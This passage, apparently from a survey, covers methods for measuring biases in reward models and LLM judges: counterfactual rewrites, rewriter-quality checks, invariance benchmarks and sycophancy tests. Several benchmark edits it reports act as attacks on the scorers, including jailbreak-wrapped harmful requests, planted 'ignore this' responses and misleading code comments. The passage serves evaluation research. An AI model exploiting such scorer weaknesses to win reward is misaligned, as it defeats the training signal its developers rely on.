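An average effect also depends on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting attributes, including bold text, lists and emojis, on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model preferred only bold text. On 64 synthetic prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, it also strongly preferred lists.

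A near-zero average effect on a broad mixture of prompts does not rule out a strong preference on one kind of prompt. If how-to questions make up 5% of the mixture, and a list adds one point to the score there and nothing elsewhere, the average effect is only 0.05 points. If lists lower the score on other prompts, the average could be zero or negative. This is why Wang and colleagues search for biases one topic at a time. The preference for lists in how-to answers may well be justified, since steps are easier to follow in a list, but a developer would still need to know about it.

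### Units

The most direct measure is the raw difference in reward, but each reward model has its own scale. In the examples Reber and colleagues print, FsfairX scores movie reviews between about −5 and −8, while ArmoRM's scores are mostly near 0.1. When a rewriter changed a text to say what a criminal justice degree does not enable graduates to do, instead of what it does, ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. That drop of 0.068 is large for ArmoRM but would be very small on FsfairX's scale.

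Reber and colleagues compare models using Cohen's $d$, which divides the effect by the standard deviation of the scores. This removes differences in scale between models but makes the result depend on the test set. For the same reward model, an effect of 0.5 points gives $d = 0.25$ if the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and $d = 1$ if the responses are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.5.

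A third option is the skew, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the version with more of the attribute scores higher. It works on any scale, and the win rate is its equivalent for judges that only choose between two responses. However, the skew ignores the size of each difference. If an attribute lowers the score by 0.1 in nine pairs and raises it by 2 in the tenth, the skew is 10%, which suggests a bias against the attribute, but the mean effect is +0.11.

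Wang and colleagues had to compare results in two different units, score points and preference rates. When a rewriter added subtle false details to answers about made-up events, Skywork-V2-8B's score rose by 2.52 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, preferred the altered version in only 15.6% of pairs. These effects have opposite signs, but their sizes aren't directly comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough conversion. If every pair differed by exactly 2.52 points, the reward model would predict that annotators choose the version with false details 93% of the time.

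Kim and colleagues instead take two different responses to a prompt, change the length of one while preserving its meaning, and record how often the reward model's ranking of the two flips. This flip rate is close to what matters when a developer selects the best of several responses, but it depends on the original gap between the scores as well as the effect of the edit. Padding that adds 0.2 points to the lower-scoring response will reverse a lead of 0.1 but not a lead of 3, so a low flip rate may only mean that the original scores were far apart.

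## Rewriting responses to isolate one attribute

The most direct way to make a counterfactual pair is to have a language model rewrite a response. A researcher prompts the language model to add or remove one attribute and leave everything else unchanged, then scores both versions with the reward model. If the rewrites changed only that attribute, the average difference between the two scores would be the attribute effect. In practice, rewriters also change other things, and those changes affect the score too.

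### What else a rewriter changes

The instruction can be very short. For RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust a response to have positive or negative sentiment "but change *nothing* else." They revised the instruction after reading the rewrites it produced. When a response was itself a question, for example, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added a line telling it not to. In one published example, an assistant had asked a user what "task rabbit" meant, and the positive rewrite explains what the company Task Rabbit does. The reward model ArmoRM's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, probably more because of the explanation than because of the sentiment.

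An off-target change is an edit to anything other than the intended attribute. Some are small. In an example from He and colleagues, a rewriter had to make the answer "FM system" begin by naming its source, and it wrote "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2 points, but the rewriter had also corrected a singular to a plural, so we can't tell from this pair how much that correction contributed. Others are larger. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a benchmark in which GPT-4 added emojis and Markdown, or references, to answers to 142 questions, and notes that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer.

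Attributes also affect one another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* points out that making an answer clearer may change its length, and that a paraphrase meant to change only the wording may alter the content.

Stricter instructions help, but they can conflict with each other. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a prompt to rewrite a well-supported scientific sentence so that it claims more than the evidence supports. The prompt allows exactly one edit, forbids changes to facts and register, and limits the change in token count to a set percentage. If the edit would shorten the sentence, the rewriter must make up the length elsewhere without adding content, which can require a second edit.

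### Why one rewrite is not enough

Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for the rewriter's version of response $y$ with the attribute present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$). The obvious estimate compares each original with its rewrite. For a response that has the attribute, it is

$$R(x,y) - R(x,\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

and for a response that lacks it,

$$R(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,y).$$

Reber and colleagues built an example in which this goes wrong. They took film reviews from IMDB and added typos to some of those that began with a vowel. They asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score. The table shows one review, in which 30% of the words had typos, with scores from the reward model FsfairX.

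| Version | Opening words | Begins with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of beginning with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 points. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, which almost certainly explains the difference.

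The direction of the error depends on whether the researcher removes the attribute or adds it. Suppose that rewriting raises every text's score by $p$ points, whatever the instruction. If the researcher removes the attribute from responses that have it, the version without the attribute gets the extra points, and the estimate is too low by $p$. Adding the attribute to responses that lack it makes the estimate too high by $p$. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, these errors cancel in the overall average, but only if $p$ is the same for both. In the vowel experiment it wasn't, because only the reviews that began with a vowel had typos to correct. If a study only adds attributes, the errors don't cancel, and it overestimates the effect of every attribute by $p$ points.

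### Rewriting twice

RATE solves this by having the rewriter undo its own edit, then comparing the two rewrites without using the original. For the review in the table, this gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The typos no longer affect the result because neither rewrite has them.

With $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and $n_0$ that lack it, the estimates of the average effects on the two groups are

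$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big].$$

The estimate of the overall effect is their average, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$. The extra rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review.

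To see when the errors cancel, divide the properties of a response into three parts. $W$ is the attribute under study. $Z$ contains everything the rewriter never alters, such as the topic and the language. $\xi$ contains everything it might alter by accident, such as spelling and formatting. RATE then needs two assumptions:

- **Direction.** After a rewrite, $\xi$ follows the same distribution whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it.
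- **Additivity.** The score is a sum, $R = a(x,W,Z) + b(x,\xi)$, so an accidental change is worth the same number of points with or without the attribute.

Take a response that has the attribute. Let $\xi'$ be its accidental properties after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ those after the second. The double-rewrite difference is

$$\big[a(x,1,Z) + b(x,\xi'')\big] - \big[a(x,0,Z) + b(x,\xi')\big].$$

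By the direction assumption, $b(x,\xi'')$ and $b(x,\xi')$ have the same average, so their difference averages to zero, leaving $a(x,1,Z) - a(x,0,Z)$. This is the true effect, because both responses in a perfect counterfactual pair would have the original $\xi$, and their $b$ terms would be identical. The single-rewrite difference also contains $b(x,\xi) - b(x,\xi')$, which was −2.0 for the review with typos.

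The cancellation happens only on average, so a single review can still give a misleading result. In another example, the rewriter changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", and the three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. The double rewrite gives −0.1, while the single rewrite gives 0.

RATE's estimates are provably unbiased if both assumptions hold, rewards are bounded, and the responses are independent samples that include some with and some without the attribute. Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Reber and colleagues note that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. They intend it to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some situations.

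For a response that has the attribute, subtracting the single-rewrite estimate from the double-rewrite estimate gives the score of the second rewrite minus the score of the original. (For a response that lacks it, the sign is reversed.) This round-trip change would be zero if the second rewrite restored the original exactly. When Reber and colleagues rewrote assistant responses twice for sentiment, ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution. The round-trip change therefore measures the rewriter's errors in score points, but it doesn't show which errors they were.

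### Tests with a known answer

In the vowel experiment, the true effect should be close to zero however many typos there are. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words in the vowel reviews, both the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence against using a single rewrite, but the test conditions favor RATE. A corrected typo stays corrected, so both rewrites have the same spelling, which nearly satisfies the direction assumption. RATE also works with partial corrections. In one printed review, GPT-4o rewrote the misspelled first sentence and left the typos in all the others. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.0520, 0.0618 and 0.0620. The remaining typos were in both rewrites, so they didn't affect the comparison.

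Another test replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. Like a reward model, it gives each text a score, but that score should depend on sentiment and hardly at all on length. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 IMDB reviews. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The difference in means rose sharply across the samples, as if the classifier rewarded length. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative, while RATE's didn't change.

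The HelpSteer experiment varied how often complex responses were also helpful. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so the experiment can only test whether estimates stay stable as that rate changes. Double rewriting was again somewhat more stable than single rewriting, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if the rewriter makes the same mistake in every sample.

### When the errors do not cancel

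Three invented cases show how double rewriting can fail. In each, the original has an attribute whose true effect on that response is zero.

| Case | Original | First rewrite (removes the attribute) | Second rewrite (restores it) | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend on direction | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Errors accumulate | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
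| Errors interact with the attribute | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

In the top row, the attribute is a formal tone. The reward model ignores tone but deducts a point for misspellings. The rewriter misspells a few words whenever it makes an answer informal and corrects them when it makes the answer formal again. Both methods therefore attribute a one-point effect to formality, although the difference in spelling causes it.

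In the middle row, every rewrite makes the prose slightly smoother and adds 0.3 points. This violates the direction assumption even though the rewriter behaves the same way in both directions, because the assumption requires $\xi$ to have the same distribution at both stages, and the text is smoother after two rewrites than after one. The error has the opposite sign for responses that started without the attribute, so in a balanced dataset the errors could cancel in the overall average even though the estimates for both groups were wrong.

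In the bottom row, the effects are not additive. The reward model adds one point for a citation only if the answer has no typos, and it subtracts two points for typos. The original has typos, so removing only its citation would leave the score at 2.0. But the rewriter also corrects the typos, and in the corrected text the citation adds a point. RATE therefore measures the effect of a citation in prose that GPT-4o has cleaned up. That could still be the more relevant number if the policy writes equally clean prose, but it isn't the effect on the original responses.

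The paper's examples include rewriting errors that depend on the direction of the change. In one negative review, the writer calls a film the worst and claims to have rated it 2 instead of 1 out of kindness. To make the review positive, GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating alone, so the review contradicts itself. The second rewrite restored "worst" and removed the contradiction. ArmoRM scored the original 0.088, the positive version 0.078 and the second rewrite 0.084, so positive sentiment appears to lower the score whether the positive version is compared with the original or with the second rewrite. The contradiction may well be the reason, and a second rewrite can't cancel its effect because only the positive version contains it.

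Removing an attribute can also destroy information that the rewriter can't restore. A user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response listed five, with artists and chart positions. GPT-4o's less helpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When it rewrote that version to be helpful again, the result was friendlier but still named no songs. The three responses scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the single rewrite gives an effect of 0.043 and the double rewrite gives 0.009. The single rewrite is probably closer to the truth here, because the list made the original response helpful. In a similar case, a summary of treatment options for anxiety was rewritten as "There are pills and talking." and then as a request for more details. The scores were 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so the double rewrite gives an effect of −0.007, which implies that helpfulness slightly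 lowers the score.

These may not be isolated cases. Reber and colleagues print shortened versions of eight randomly chosen examples from the helpfulness experiment. For the seven that started out helpful, the single-rewrite differences average 0.038, while the double-rewrite differences average almost exactly zero. Seven examples are far too few to estimate an effect, but they suggest that RATE may understate the value of attributes that consist of information. The round-trip change is large both when a rewriter corrects typos and when it loses a list of songs. The double rewrite is more trustworthy in the first case and the single rewrite in the second, so someone has to read the rewrites to know which to use.

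He et al. provide further evidence that the two directions differ. Using 50 pairs, they had GPT-5-mini add behaviors to responses or remove them. Two language models then rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change while changing little else.

| Instruction to the rewriter | Rated by | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the behavior | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
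| Add or remove the behavior | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Same, with the relevant passages marked | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Same, with the relevant passages marked | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

One of their examples suggests why removing an attribute is harder than adding one. The rewriter only had to insert "No—cattle cannot fly" to make a response about whether cattle can fly begin with a direct answer, but it had to recast two sentences to remove the direct answer from the start of another response. Marking the passages to edit nearly closed the gap between removal and addition. But that procedure also discards behaviors that don't clearly distinguish the two responses, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding difficult cases.

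### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to FsfairX, ArmoRM and a model from NCSOFT, using film reviews, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on a Reddit forum. Single and double rewriting gave noticeably different effect estimates for these models, so the second rewrite also matters outside the artificial tests.

One ELI5 answer explains why people shake their limbs after stretching. The table gives ArmoRM's scores.

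| Version | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shorter | 0.113 |
| Rewrite | Longer | 0.127 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Shorter | 0.138 |

Added length raises the score by 0.013 points when estimated with a single rewrite, but lowers it by 0.011 when estimated with a double rewrite. The final version is short, but also neater than the original, which contained a broken link. Forum posts often have stray formatting and missing capitals that GPT-4o fixes as it rewrites, so lengthening them once tends to make length look better than it is.

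RATE found a much smaller effect of length than the difference in means did, partly because of how the answers were lengthened. GPT-4o had to make each answer longer and change nothing else, and in this example it made the same points in more words. A difference in means also counts the effect of the extra information that longer answers often contain. RATE's result is therefore good evidence that wordiness affects these reward models' scores less than people had assumed. A policy trained on those scores could still learn to write long answers, since adding information could raise its score.

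RATE found that the NCSOFT model corrects for length less than it had seemed to and may penalize complexity, but these findings are harder to interpret. NCSOFT had trained the model on OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter the biases found in FsfairX. If FsfairX had only a small length effect, there was less to correct. A correction aimed at length could also have lowered the scores of complex answers, because longer answers are often more complex. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so both conclusions depend on the direction and additivity assumptions. These assumptions are more plausible for length than for complexity, because simplifying an answer may discard details that a second rewrite can't recover.

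### Checking the rewrites

Instead of correcting a rewriter's errors, researchers can try to prevent them and then check that few remain. Wang and colleagues did this in their search for unknown biases. Their formal definition compares rewrites of the same response with and without the attribute, which would cancel any improvement common to both. To save money, they used the original as the version without the attribute. This leaves a single rewrite that only adds attributes, so any general improvement from rewriting inflates every result. To guard against this, they instructed the rewriter to leave mistakes and other flaws in the original alone unless the edit required changing them. They also instructed it to preserve the approximate length, style and tone.

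They then checked the pairs in four ways, starting with whether the rewrites had the attribute at all. GPT-5-mini looked for each of 17 attributes in the originals and in the rewrites. These are four of the results:

| Attribute | Present in originals | Present in rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Affirms that vigilance shows responsible skepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% |
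| Long, multi-sentence bullets in TikTok ideas | 29.7% | 77.3% |

The other rewrites had their attribute at least 91.8% of the time. Failed rewrites dilute the estimate. For the TikTok attribute, the share of responses with long bullets rose by only 47.6 percentage points, so if long bullets raised the score by one point, the average difference would be about 0.48. The check covers only rewrites that add an attribute, but rewrites that remove one can also fail. One HelpSteer response in the RATE examples scored 0.15391 in all three versions, so GPT-4o probably returned it unchanged.

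Wang and colleagues next checked whether different rewriters agreed. They used models from three companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), and the score changes from any two of them were positively correlated across responses. For the four attributes they plotted, the distributions were mostly similar too. In the final test, a bias had to be significant for at least two of the three rewriters. This protects against one model's odd habits but not against habits that all three share, such as tidying prose. It also doesn't help when adding the attribute changes something else about the response. For example, one attribute was describing common mistakes that lead to people getting caught. The original response to a request for help sneaking into a concert was "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite added a list of such mistakes, which lengthened the response from 5 words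 to 29. Any rewriter would have had to lengthen that refusal, so agreement between rewriters can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of length.

For the third check, GPT-5-mini scored the pairs from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the responses differ only in the intended attribute. The great majority scored 9 or 10. A pair that scored 9 may still contain off-target changes, because the rubric allows an 8 or 9 for minor changes that aren't strictly necessary but make the text read more naturally. GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters, so it may have missed changes that it tends to make itself.

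Finally, one language model guessed the attribute from an original and its rewrite, and another compared the guess with the real description. The guess and the description were essentially the same in most cases, which shows that the intended change was usually the most noticeable difference between the two responses. The test is weak evidence about smaller differences, such as a corrected comma, because the first model was asked to name only one attribute.

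Comparing an edit with a paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged can test for part of what these checks miss. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes of wording. They studied edits to prompts, not to responses scored by a reward model. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it 14.1% of the time. The swap alone would have suggested a gender bias, but the model was about as sensitive to rewording. The paraphrase should alter a similar share of the tokens to the edit, because larger paraphrases changed more answers on two of the three medical decisions they tested.

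A researcher could do the same with a reward model by having the rewriter paraphrase each response without changing the attribute, then subtracting the average change in score. This would remove the effect of generally better prose, but not of errors that occur only when the rewriter adds the attribute, such as the film review that contradicts its own rating. A paraphrase can also change the meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and it is then a poor baseline.

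None of the checks can establish that the attribute caused the whole change in score. Reber and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for the quality of a counterfactual, so judging one is subjective. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their attributes are fully separated from other changes. The checks also measure how much the text changed, which can be very different from how much the score changed as a result. Triple spaces leave every word in place, and a reader skimming for differences in content could overlook them, but Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher scores to responses that had them. If a rewriter accidentally introduced a change that small, the pair could pass all four checks and still give the wrong estimate of the attribute's effect.

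## Edits that should leave the score unchanged

An invariance test starts from an edit that should not change the score. The tester might add a space before each full stop, then check whether the same answer still scores higher than the other. CheckList used such edits on classifiers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the prompts and responses in RewardBench and tested ten reward models from near the top of that benchmark's leaderboard. Seven give each response a score, and the other three are language models that read both responses and choose one.

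### Twenty-eight edits to one benchmark

In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one animal too many. The edits are of three types:

- Controlled edits put the text into a fixed template, so its meaning can't change. One template adds ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both responses. Another copies "Dolphin and shark" above the prompt and tells the model to ignore it.
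- Naturalistic edits imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, speech recognition errors and rewording. A paraphrase turns the prompt into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." These edits usually preserve the meaning, but nothing guarantees it.
- Domain-targeted edits fit one kind of task. For Python questions, one edit adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. Comments don't affect what a program does.

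A reward model may be right to take points off an answer buried in quotation marks, even though the answer still means the same. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly compare rankings, and most of their edits apply equally to both responses. Their measure is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the accuracy on the edited pairs. These are some of the largest drops, along with two smaller ones:

| Type | Edit | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
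|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Encode the prompt by shifting each letter two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Controlled | Copy the chosen response above the prompt, to be ignored | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Naturalistic | Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase the prompt and responses | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |
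| Domain-targeted | Label correct code "bad" and wrong code "good" | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| Domain-targeted | Append the other response's program to each program | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 15% |
| Domain-targeted | Wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt | Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 91% | 8% |
| Domain-targeted | Swap the answer formats of correct and wrong math solutions | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |

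Five of these accuracies are below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that could no longer tell which answer was better would have an accuracy near 50%, as GRM-Llama3-8B did with the look-alike letters. An accuracy of 10% means something in the edited text makes the wrong answer score higher 90% of the time.

In a second test of the Python comments, Wu and colleagues put "# bad" after every line of both programs, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B was still right 90% of the time. Identical comments hardly disturb its ranking, so the words "good" and "bad" must account for most of the drop in accuracy. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% accuracy when the labels were misleading.

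Appending a correct program to a wrong one, and vice versa, produces two responses that contain the same code in opposite orders. Only the first program in each response runs, because it ends by returning a result. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 nevertheless gave the higher score to the response that starts with the wrong program 85% of the time.

The math test exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one has it under the heading "# Answer". This is an annotation artifact like those in SNLI, and a reward model could use it to pick the correct solution without checking the arithmetic. When the two formats were swapped, scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, so at least some of the models had been rewarding the box. Not all of them depended on it, since InternLM2-20B-Reward went from 94% to 95%.

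The edits also change which model ranks first. Of the seven models that score responses separately, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A fall in accuracy can have three quite different causes. The edit may move scores erratically, up for some responses and down for others. It may push them consistently in one direction. Or it may have changed the quality of some answers, in which case the new ranking could be correct. (A reward model normally gives identical text the same score every time, so the noise here is variation from one response to another.)

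Signed score differences help distinguish these. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. If six pairs each have a margin of 1.0 and an edit reverses the ranking of two of them, accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, as it does in every row of this invented table.

| Cause | Change in margin for each pair | Mean change | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
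| Noise | −1.5, +1.4, −1.3, +1.6, +0.2, −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Consistent push | −1.2, −0.9, −1.1, −0.8, −0.9, −0.8 | −0.95 | −5.8 |
| Two damaged answers | −2.5, 0.0, −2.3, +0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Random noise averages out across pairs of original and edited answers, while a general bias shifts the score in the same direction in every pair. If the edit has damaged two of the answers, the score changes a lot in those two pairs and hardly at all in most others. A strong bias that applies only to certain prompts could produce the same pattern, so it is worth reading the pairs with large changes to see which explanation fits.

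Signed differences can't distinguish a bias from a small loss of quality that affects every response, such as the loss from typos. Researchers have to judge whether an edit affects quality, and they often assume that it doesn't. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for instance, adds spelling and punctuation noise to responses using fixed rules that never add, remove or reorder content words. It treats the original labels as still valid without checking each altered text.

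Accuracy can hide or exaggerate an edit's effect on a reward model. When Wu and colleagues appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the text, QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, which can hardly reflect better judgment. They also found edits that barely affected accuracy but drastically changed the scores, which could destabilize reinforcement learning.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, turned the signed comparison into a statistical test. For each pair, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the chosen response, $M_i$ before the edit and $M_i'$ after it. With $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$, the effect size is

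$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta_i)}.$$

If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the average is as large as the one observed. If this is rare, noise is an unlikely explanation. A reward model fails only if the fall in confidence is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a tolerance the user sets. Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of edit, so they also correct for the increased chance of false alarms from running many tests.

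This test can miss biases in two ways. It detects only falls in confidence, so an edit that consistently favors the chosen responses passes. Confidence also changes little when the margin is large. A fall in the margin from 6 to 4 lowers confidence only from 99.8% to 98.2%, whereas a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 73% to 27%. Testing for changes in the margin itself, in both directions, would avoid both problems.

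### Correct and incorrect answers in different styles

Other tests fix which answer is correct and vary the style of both. RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built in 2024, was an early example. Each answer appears in three styles, from short to detailed with Markdown, which gives nine pairings of a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" pairings and the less elaborate style in the three "hard" ones. The styles match in the three "normal" pairings.

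The model with the best average at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was 89.0% accurate on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, its accuracy was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code. If style had only added noise, the easy and hard accuracies would have been about equal, so the 42-point gap indicates a bias toward elaborate answers.

Some of that effect may come from differences in content, because GPT-4o wrote the short answers by summarizing the detailed ones. In the chat category, short correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed incorrect ones average 406. Despite its error, the longer answer may contain much useful information that the short one lacks. Comparing detailed answers with and without Markdown isolates the effect of formatting better, since GPT-4o was told to remove only the formatting.

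Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, cover more attributes with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests 11 judges and seven reward models for 12 biases. They distinguish bias from ordinary error, such as when a judge prefers an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 because it missed the mistake. To exclude such errors, they count only the pairs that a scorer ranked correctly before the edit. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of these pairs that the scorer ranks incorrectly after it.

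The pairs come from a dataset of human preferences. For seven of the biases, including length, formatting, flattery and confident tone, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrites both responses, weakening the attribute in the better response and adding it to the worse one. Gemini-2.5-Pro then compares the rewritten responses, and Zhou and colleagues discard any pair where it no longer agrees with the human preference. In one discarded pair, the user wrote "I want to argue with you". Gemini-2.0-Flash was supposed to make the worse response look more attractive, but turned it into a useful guide to debating.

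The sensitivity rate still includes noise, because an edit with no consistent direction will reverse some correct rankings. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count the rankings that went from wrong to right:

| Scorer | Accuracy before edits | Sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
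| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |

Noise alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test checks this. With $b$ changes from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The test statistic is about 242 for the Llama reward model, which rules out noise as the whole explanation, and about 3.6 for the Skywork model, just short of the usual threshold of 3.84. The two models were almost equally accurate before the edits, but only the Llama model shows a clear overall shift toward the injected attributes. Much of the Skywork model's 11.4% could be instability.

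These totals combine several biases, so a bias toward one attribute could cancel a bias against another. The filter may also add to the changes from wrong to right, because it removes pairs that became harder for Gemini-2.5-Pro after rewriting, which could leave the edited pairs easier than the originals. The totals may therefore understate the Skywork model's bias.

Formatting reversed 20.4% of its correct rankings and length 15.5%, but citations and appeals to authority reversed only 3.6%. Across all the scorers, Zhou and colleagues found that the most persistent problems were length, formatting and, for the judges only, the order of the two responses.

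### An audit of five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) designed a separate test for each bias. They tested five reward models: an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four recent ones, three of them from the Skywork-V2 series.

The length test used grade-school math problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the original and expanded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

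The uncertainty test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. This edit can change the answer's quality, so the test did not require equal scores. A direct correct answer should rank highest, followed by a hesitant correct one, a hesitant wrong one and a direct wrong one.

The sycophancy test added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. It used only questions for which the reward model gave the correct option the highest score without the suggestion. If the model then favored the user's wrong answer, an inability to identify the correct answer could not explain the error.

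| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution | Prefers long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hesitant | Sides with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
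| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% is almost entirely a preference for length. The recent models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A grader could reasonably deduct something for using 477 words on a simple problem, but not enough to rank a wrong solution higher. The expansion may also have introduced mistakes, and lower scores for those mistakes would look like a penalty for length.

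AllenAI-Llama-8B is the same model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 in JudgeBiasBench, where length appears to have the opposite effect. There, making the worse response longer and the better one shorter reversed 38.2% of the model's correct rankings. Both results can be right, because the JudgeBiasBench prompts are more varied, the shortened responses may have lost useful content, and the sensitivity rate also counts noise. Neither result shows that this model simply rewards or penalizes long answers.

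Fein and colleagues also found a position bias that earlier work had not studied in reward models. It concerns the order of options listed in a prompt, since the order of the responses can't affect a reward model's scores. The researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D and recorded the accuracy at each. On grade-school math, the standard deviation across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the other reward models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was only 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

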